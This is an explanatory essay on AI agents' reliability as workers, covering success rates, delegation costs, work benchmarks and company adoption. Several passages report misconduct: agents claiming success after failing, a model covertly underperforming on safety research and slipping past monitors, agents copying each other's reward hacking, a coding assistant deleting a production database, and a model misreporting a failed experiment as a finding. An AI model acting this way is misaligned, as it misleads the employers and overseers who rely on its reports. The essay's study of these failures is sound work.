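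A better test is to make the same kind of task longer and longer, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did with nine models and 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as it would if every step had the same chance of failure. At 99% success per step, an agent would complete 100 steps 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it would complete them 90% of the time. Small improvements in reliability per step can therefore make long tasks feasible quite suddenly.

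In the remaining combinations, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then declined sharply. Under both patterns, an employer who tries an agent on short jobs first and gets good results has little assurance that it will succeed on longer ones.

People also become less reliable on longer tasks. In METR's original data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still on more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 6%. Ord suggests people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the average also mixes people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern. The people tested were professionals working quickly on unfamiliar tasks, so their 50% success rate doesn't show how often employees fail at their own jobs.

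### When a second attempt helps

Some failures are random. An agent may choose a bad approach on one attempt and a good one on the next, so retrying can fix the problem. Other failures are consistent because the agent lacks a skill or always misreads the same instruction, so retrying adds expense without fixing the problem.

GPT-5 always completes about a third of two-hour tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so only some of its failures are random. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks it sometimes completes, it completes 50% of all the tasks on a single attempt. This rises to 58% with two attempts and 65% with four, but it cannot exceed 67% because GPT-5 never completes the remaining third. If every failure were random, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, GPT-5 would complete 94% of the tasks within four attempts.

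Even these gains depend on identifying the successful attempt. A program can do that if the task comes with good tests, but for a market analysis or a letter to a client, a person would have to read all four versions.

Consistency can also be useful, because an employer with a recurring job can try an agent on it several times and keep the agent only if it does well. The trial has to be fairly long. METR runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 61% has a one-in-twenty chance of passing all six runs. A perfect score on such a test is therefore far from proving that an agent can work unsupervised.

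Agents succeed on several runs in a row more often than the headline horizons suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites a 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult for an agent, it would be nearly eight times shorter, based on GPT-5's curve. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from tasks it cannot do, and an employer can learn to avoid assigning it at least some of those.

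### Consistency in newer agents

Two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in reliability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each engineering task, in code they had not seen before. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5.

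Opus 5.5 is the better choice for an employer who can run several attempts and test them cheaply, and Astra is better for one who needs the first attempt to be right. Astra's consistency is more valuable for a drop-in worker, but it succeeded on all five runs for only 42% of the tasks it solved at least once.

Average scores can completely hide how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of the models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but its results on the same task varied the most between runs. Its overall score stayed stable because lucky runs on some tasks offset unlucky runs on others. A client whose task gets an unlucky run still receives bad work.

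Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows 15 agents on questions that often require web research and on simulated customer service. One of its measures is outcome consistency, which for a success rate p on repeated runs of one task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

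The Princeton team found that accuracy rose steadily across models released over 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the research questions. Agents handled tool failures well, but some gave different results when the testers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

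The slow rise in the overall reliability score understates the progress an employer would see. The least accurate agent on the tracker got 16.7% of its tasks right and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate got 80.0% right and scored 0.85. A model that begins to succeed sometimes at tasks it always failed before becomes more useful but less consistent. The tracker also does not include models released since the summer.

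Under more realistic conditions, most of the added failures seem to persist when agents try again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that have obstacles added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% with the obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but with the obstacles it solved only 44% even when it had four attempts at each task.

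All 13 models that had four attempts at each task lost more tasks to obstacles by failing every attempt than by failing only some, so retries would recover less than half of those losses. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the ones with obstacles, so newer models may be improving at handling obstacles in ways that ordinary benchmark rankings do not show.

### When delegation pays

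An agent doesn't have to be very reliable to save money. Suppose that a person charges H = $400 for a task, an agent's attempt costs c = $20, and checking the result costs v = $100. If the agent fails, the person does the task after all. With a success rate of p, the expected cost of delegating is

c + v + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H if

p > (c + v) ÷ H = 120 ÷ 400 = 30%

The threshold is the same if the employer reruns the agent until it succeeds, provided that its failures are random. If the agent consistently fails at a task, the employer could keep paying for attempts without ever getting a success.

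Without checking, the employer saves $100 but bears the consequences of every error. If an error costs L = $4,000, including the work of putting it right, unchecked delegation is cheaper than the person if

c + (1 − p) × L < H, or p > 1 − 380 ÷ 4,000 = 90.5%

Even when an agent passes this threshold, its work may be worth checking. At a 95% success rate, the expected cost is $220 without checking and $140 with it. Checking saves money until the success rate reaches about 97%, which is close to the 98% or more that METR says some work needs.

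If the costs stayed in the same proportions at every task length, GPT-5 would, based on its curve, be worth using on tasks of up to about six and a half hours with checking, but only nine minutes without. Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7% of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, would also pass the 30% threshold for use with checking but fall far short of the 90% needed without it.

Several of the assumptions favour the agent. One is that the checker finds every mistake. If the checker misses one in five and the client receives the bad work, the required success rate rises from 30% to 75%. Some results also take nearly as long to check as to produce, such as a financial model in which the checker has to trace every formula. If checking costs $300, the agent needs an 80% success rate even if the checker finds every mistake.

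However, a failed attempt is usually worth something. If a person can repair one for $200, a failure costs $320, including the attempt and the check, so the agent would save money even if every task needed repair. People make errors too. If the $400 professional makes a $4,000 mistake 5% of the time, the threshold for unchecked delegation falls from 90.5% to 85.5%.

An error can cost far more than $4,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that autonomy makes failures costly. In an extreme case in July 2025, a coding assistant deleted a production database. The most common safety failures in the Princeton tests were incorrect charges and refunds, which a company might not notice until customers complained. Restricting what an agent can delete or pay for lowers L, and for many jobs this may be easier than raising p.

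Agents can therefore be profitable well before they are drop-in workers. The arithmetic supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that companies would find agents valuable, but a person still has to read, test and repair their work.

### Faults that make checking necessary

Employers could spend less time checking agents' work if agents reliably reported their own failures. They could then accept most of the work unread and check only the tasks the agent flagged. Princeton researchers found that newer models are better at estimating how often they are right overall, but have not clearly improved at predicting which tasks they will get wrong. An agent that correctly expects to fail 20% of its tasks doesn't help an employer much if it can't identify which ones.

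Many agents also report success when they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in the Claude Code scaffold, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with the agent saying the work was complete. The models were older than today's best ones, so the proportion may have fallen. Employers also can't avoid failures just by giving agents the cheaper jobs. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid freelance programming jobs.

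Guessing is a related problem. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

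Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers, and the one with a 4% rate gives about two. The second model could save an employer a great deal of checking. At work, an agent can often look up a fact instead of guessing, but only if it detects that its answer is uncertain. The low rates for the Gemini models suggest that developers can reduce guessing considerably.

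A model can also work below its ability without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as research to make AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

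The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks the model should arguably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Most employers don't assign work of this sort, so the result is weak evidence about how agents handle invoices or spreadsheets. But holding back without saying so would be a serious problem in any job. A manager who sees one mediocre result can't tell whether the task was difficult or the agent held back, and OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI found the gap only by comparing many results on matched tasks, which few employers could do.

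Using more agents to check the first may not solve these problems, because agents can copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to reduce the cheating, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

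This makes double-checking less effective. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad work independently, only 1% gets past both. If the second checker accepts whatever the first one accepted, the figure stays at 10%, even though the company has paid for two checks. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work might help, but it would also prevent them from collaborating as colleagues do. Agents have also exceeded their instructions in tests, so an employer has to monitor what they do as well as what they deliver.

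## Whole assignments judged by clients and employers

Most clients care whether they can use the finished work, not how many checkpoints a contractor passed, so several newer tests have people judge whether a client or an employer would accept what an agent delivers. On one set of 240 freelance projects, the share for which the best agent produced acceptable work rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Epoch AI has also tried agents on its own employees' tasks, and no model has yet met its standard for an employee.

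### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains projects from 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, music and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Professionals had already completed every project, mostly as paid freelance work. The projects took them more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total, or less than $24 an hour.

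Most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from experienced freelancers on the site Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The majority decides:

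automation rate = projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's ÷ all projects

The judges also use the freelancer's work as the standard for how careful the agent must be, so they don't penalise the agent for leaving out something minor that the freelancer left out too. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

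The judges took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the judgments were sound. They checked every success themselves and found no wrongly rejected work in a review of 50 randomly chosen projects. They expected agreement to fall as agents improved and their mistakes became harder to spot.

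### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
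| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Acceptable results rose from six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to 99 (41.3%). The sampling error for Fable 5.2 is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain its lead over the other models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project.

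Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, ran the human judging for the July results, which appear in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1% instead of 15.8%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology article, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes on the full 240.

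Part of the increase since 2025 comes from a better setup for the agents. In the first round, a session on Scale AI's simulated desktop ended after an hour by default. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent also reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found the review useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

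Earlier, better testing conditions alone did not have a large effect. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the testers had installed more software and extended the time limit. But the review step was added later, so it is hard to tell how much of the July gains came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

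The November scores come from Anthropic, which makes three of the four models and doesn't name the judges on its product page. Who judged the work matters because when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, the agent accepted far too much. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a client couldn't rely on its judgments because it accepted more than twice as much work as people did.

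Anthropic's figures are unlikely to be inflated to the same extent. If they were, Fable 5.2's real rate would be 14% to 18%, but Fable 5.1's would be only 6% to 8%, about half of what human judges gave the older Fable 5. Either way, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as any other model in Anthropic's table.

### Is it cheaper than the freelancer?

In October 2025 an attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. It set these limits high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects.

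If each attempt cost the full $150 limit, attempts at a median-priced project ($200) would save money only if more than 75% succeeded, even if checking cost nothing. For an average-priced project (about $600), the threshold would be 25%. Fable 5 missed both thresholds. Fable 5.2 would pass the 25% threshold if its attempts cost no more, and its price per token is lower than Fable 5.1's. Many attempts probably cost much less than the limit, which would make the actual thresholds lower.

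The first agents also succeeded mostly on the cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but freelancers had charged only $1,720 for that work, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. An automation rate counts a $50 sound effect and a $10,000 animation equally, so the rate can rise well before clients could save a similar share of their spending.

### Which projects still fail

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. In about 18% of cases, the agent handed in a damaged or empty file, or one in the wrong format. About 36% of its products were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In one set of architectural pictures, the house looked different from one view to the next. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected 46% of products.

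The successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, created logos and wrote code for interactive charts.

By July the failures had become harder to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. A jeweller would notice this, but someone glancing at the picture might not.

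In another project, a client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was a crude, untextured shape. A judge could see this only by opening the model in the right software, and the Center for AI Safety thinks its AI judge was too generous because it couldn't reliably do that. A client might not find out until a builder tried to use the model.

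Fable 5's plan and model for the same home were the most accurate of the three AI versions, but they would not have been accepted as finished work either. Most of the agents' failures are therefore in work that someone has to check by looking at it or using it. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found a similar weakness in architecture, game development and web development, where agents couldn't check what they had made.

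When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's estimate of about a working week for software is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with a week of architectural drawing.

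### What the projects leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with the client (such as tutoring) or a team (such as project management). They also excluded search-engine marketing, because its results take time to appear, and jobs that involve a client's live systems. The agents' instructions included "Do not ask any questions," though a good freelancer often asks what the client wants before spending 20 hours on a job.

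The researchers also excluded fields in which most jobs are open-ended, long-term contracts, because they wanted projects with a clear end. This exclusion matters even more for a forecast about remote workers, because those contracts are the freelance work most like employment.

Some of the choices make the RLI harder for AI. The researchers left out most written content because models could already produce much of it. All the work had to be viewable in a web browser, so the projects lean heavily towards images, video and 3D models, on which AI has been weak. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the testers' Linux machines, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. An automation rate of 41.3% could therefore be too low or too high for remote work in general, depending on how much of that work is writing and how much is dealing with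 people.

Outsiders also can do little to check the test, because only ten projects are public. Publishing the others would let developers train on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the RLI the verdict "Not enough info".

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks from the organisation's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results.

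The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a site that worked and looked good. But many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and it lacked some features, including a way to compare two scenarios.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts. Ho supplied the data, the topic and examples of earlier articles. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and offered explanations the data didn't support. Ho then gave the model about 40 comments over two rounds, as an editor might for a colleague. The final draft was readable but still had so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start again.

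The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious. Claude, working in a browser, couldn't copy the whole text at once and eventually began reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

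Ho had chosen tasks that should be difficult for AI, and a person with more time to prepare the instructions might have got better results. Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029.

### The employee standard

Epoch expanded this trial into the Epoch Automation Reports. The October 2026 edition covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

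In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye score AI models on each task by the share of criteria they meet, using the criteria Epoch would apply to a human employee's work. Epoch would be content to hand over a task to a model that scored 100% on it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the criteria it misses may be the difficult ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

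One task was to run a pilot experiment, a small trial that helps researchers plan a larger study. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and set a token budget, the maximum each model could write per question. Models that reason at length can use up the budget before they reach an answer. Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer.

Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have noticed the blanks, raised the limit and repeated those runs. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly when it had room to finish, but lost 22% of its runs at random, its measured accuracy would be 47%. Someone who read only the report might conclude that the model was weak and plan the larger study around that mistake.

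In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a simple chart. Models generally did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding, and worse when they had to exercise judgment or learn a pattern from examples.

Hong and colleagues removed one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

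*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, although two of the six lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The standard is demanding, since people's work often needs revision too. Ho usually gets many comments on a draft before publishing it. It matters more to an employer whether an agent's work gets good enough after the comments a new hire would need, and in Ho's writing task it didn't. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample of office work, but an employer deciding what to delegate would learn more from such a trial than from a general benchmark.

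In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues report a similar verdict from researchers who judged agents' work on their own unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers rejected both results. Unpublished questions are a good test because agents can't have seen the answers in their training data. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that agents do worse on tasks that need expert judgment.

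### Tests with higher scores

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, produced much more favourable results. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a quote for a medical-equipment customer and compiling a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's and say which they prefer.

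By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tied another 14%. Counting ties as successes, it scored 74%, so GDPval was already of limited use for distinguishing the best models. By then, GPT-5.2 had scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

Agents' Last Exam has changed even faster. More than 300 experts helped the University of California, Berkeley, create it. In June, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.0%. Many models scored zero on the hardest tasks.

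In OpenAI's later figures, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 64.5%, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about 59%. These figures may not use the same scoring as the June results, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Fable 5.2 completed twice as many of the RLI's projects as GPT-6 Astra, despite their similar scores on this test. Employers who need floor plans could reasonably choose a different model from those who need data analysis.

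### Why the scores differ

| Test | What the agent receives | How its work is scored | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and the files needed | People compare the whole product with a professional's | 41.3%, Fable 5.2 |
| GDPval | A full description and any files needed | Experts choose between it and a human expert's work | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| APEX-Agents | A task and many files, most of them irrelevant | An AI checks it against a list of facts | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
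| Epoch Automation Reports | A staff task for which it has to gather context | Share of the criteria for an employee's work | 65%, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents results are from February 2026, so newer models would probably score higher on both.

The kind of work explains much of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. In both, people compared the AI's work with a professional's, and the agent received the information it needed. But most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually result in an office document. The RLI's projects require pictures, sound, video and 3D models, and take people about four times as long on average. Project length made little difference within the RLI, so the type of product probably matters more.

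How fully a task is specified also matters. GDPval's instructions include everything relevant, so the agent doesn't have to find out which price list applies or whom to ask. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and law that take experts only about two hours, but its file systems contain duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Opus 4.6 scored just 30%, which suggests that searching through disorganized files adds difficulty, although experts and AI models had also revised the tasks to make them harder.

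Partial credit makes Epoch's tasks look easier than they are, just as it put scores on OSWorld 2.0 and AA-Briefcase far above the share of finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks and 20.8% on the RLI, which gives no credit for unfinished projects. Under that rule, Astra would have scored zero on Epoch's tasks, because none of its work was acceptable without changes. Epoch's tasks also require knowing what the organisation considers a good chart or a sound experiment, whereas the RLI's clients had written down what they wanted.

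A score can depend as much on the judge as on the model. The AI judge on the RLI more than doubled the scores of the newest models, and developers have a reason to prefer AI judges because human judges are slow and expensive. AI judges are less of a problem on APEX-Agents, where they mostly check answers against definite facts. They are least suitable for judging a ring or an animation, which takes some of the same skills as making one.

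### What a high score would mean

Brand and Burnham expect progress on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think near-perfect scores would show that AI could take over whole professions. In all three tests, the agent receives one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. Nobody changes the brief halfway through, and the agent doesn't need to know the employer's strategy or remember last month's project.

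They compare the effect high-scoring agents would have with the effect coding agents have had on programmers. A designer whose agent could complete nearly every RLI project would spend less time drawing and more time finding out what clients want, writing briefs and checking the results. Projects could take far fewer hours without the agent being the worker Aschenbrenner described, who does those other parts of the job too.

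Ho made a similar point about Epoch's podcast. If an AI became better than the staff at preparing questions, the staff would still have to ask good follow-ups. Automating one part of a job often makes another part the bottleneck, and people tend to notice that part only once the rest has become easy. So Ho didn't expect to lose the job as soon as AI could do the three tasks.

A test for drop-in workers would need longer stretches of connected work in a realistic setting. The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to this than a single brief does by simulating nine-hour workdays, and Fable 5.2 had a completion rate of 69.6% on it. But a simulated day is still much shorter than the weeks-long projects in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

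## Agents inside companies and their effect on jobs

Many companies already use agents that fall well short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In August 2026, 40% of people surveyed at large organisations said their organisation was scaling up agents. People still steer or check much of the work, and few companies have seen a large effect on profits or staffing. Aschenbrenner expected a slow period like this, followed by a sudden jump once the drop-in worker arrived. His critics expect change to stay gradual even if the models keep improving quickly.

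### Why the gains might come all at once

In a single paragraph of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the AI systems that come before the drop-in remote worker will need "tons of schlep", or tedious work, because companies will have to change their workflows and build software around them. He expects the drop-in worker to be far easier to integrate, presumably because companies already know how to take on staff.

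He thinks the tedious work could take longer than the remaining improvements to the models. If so, companies would still be fitting older systems into their business when the drop-in worker arrived, and would then go from using a small part of what AI can do to using most of it. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect and writes that the jump in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous".

Suppose an agent would save a company $50,000 a year on an office task, but connecting it to the company's systems costs $200,000. The project would take four years to pay for itself, and better models may make it obsolete before then, so it makes sense for the company to wait. If setup cost only $5,000, it would pay for itself in just over five weeks. Thousands of companies that had been waiting could then adopt agents in the same year, even if the agents had become only slightly more capable.

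The argument also makes the forecast hard to test early. If Aschenbrenner is right, AI should have a modest effect on the economy until shortly before the drop-in remote worker arrives. The main opposing view also predicts a modest effect, so seeing one in 2026 doesn't favor either view.

### Why organisations might set the pace

That opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the invention of methods.

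Their forecast doesn't assume that the models will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so better technical design can't remove them. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, for example, discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows that the delay in replacing it does harm.

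They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that aren't the main cause of delay. Earlier software already made the easy parts of office work fast, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. If a contract takes a day to draft and six weeks to get through approvals, an agent that drafts it in a minute saves one day. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the time they save to produce more arguments.

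Making AI available also doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compares the process with the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The bigger gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. He also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Projections now show radiology growing for decades, so Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

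A defender of the essay could reply that, unlike a motor, which can't rearrange a factory, a capable enough agent could do much of its own integration by reading the company's procedures, asking about the gaps and writing the connecting software. This is a good reply about barriers inside a company but a much weaker one about outside barriers, because a skilled agent still wouldn't have a medical licence, and clients wouldn't have to accept its signature. Bookkeeping for small firms and web design have few such barriers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for medicine than for remote work in general.

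In a 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents have come closer to this than many people expected, but they still need too much setup and checking to clearly meet his condition.

Narayanan hasn't changed his position so far. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allowed that the framework might stop applying after a future break in the trend, for example if AI began to build better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would set the pace more than the models' abilities.

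### What it takes to employ an agent

How easily an employer can drop in an agent depends partly on how much it has to set up that a new hire wouldn't need. TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026) lists data, identity, workflows and testing as the areas where companies now get stuck.

| | A new hire | An agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Gets an account with the access the job needs | Gets its own account or borrows a user's access, usually with extra limits on what it can change |
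| Access to data | Learns what is confidential and whom to tell | Needs rules about what it may read and where it may repeat it |
| Procedures | Picks up many of them from colleagues | Often needs someone to write them down as fixed steps |
| Review | Gets close supervision at first and less later | Often has a person check each result or approve each important action |
| Errors | Shares responsibility with the employer | Leaves the employer or a named person responsible |

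*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, describes something close to onboarding an agent as a colleague. The agent, called Team Agent, was deployed for five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, so teams could share files with it as they would with a person. It scheduled meetings, filed bug reports and summarised discussions, and it could do these things without being asked.

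The accounts seem to have caused little trouble. An administrator chose which folders and bug lists the agent could read by default, and members could adjust its access to their own files.

Deciding what it could repeat was much harder for the agent. When someone asked how a poster was coming along, the agent shared a link to the unfinished draft, which the poster's owner didn't want anyone to see. The developers kept the agent's private conversations out of its group chats to protect confidences. But a good project manager would act in the group on what people had said privately, and this restriction prevented the agent from doing so. Some staff moved sensitive discussions about hiring to channels the agent couldn't read.

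The agent also missed unwritten procedures. It treated old notes as current policy and left so many comments about supposed contradictions between documents that several developers spent part of a morning on them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. A new hire might do that once, but a colleague would soon explain that fixing bugs isn't a vice-president's job.

It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people giving instructions. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) describes having a similar experience with Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that puts Claude in a team's Slack channels. Claude followed instructions from everyone and produced a lot of material, but its role was unclear both to the team and to Claude.

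Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people, whom they chose partly to include both enthusiasts and critics, so the study doesn't show how common each problem was. One participant called the agent a "lifesaver". Some of the problems came from making the agent so proactive, a decision a company could reverse. But participants generally wanted the agent to earn its autonomy gradually, and employers treat new staff in much the same way.

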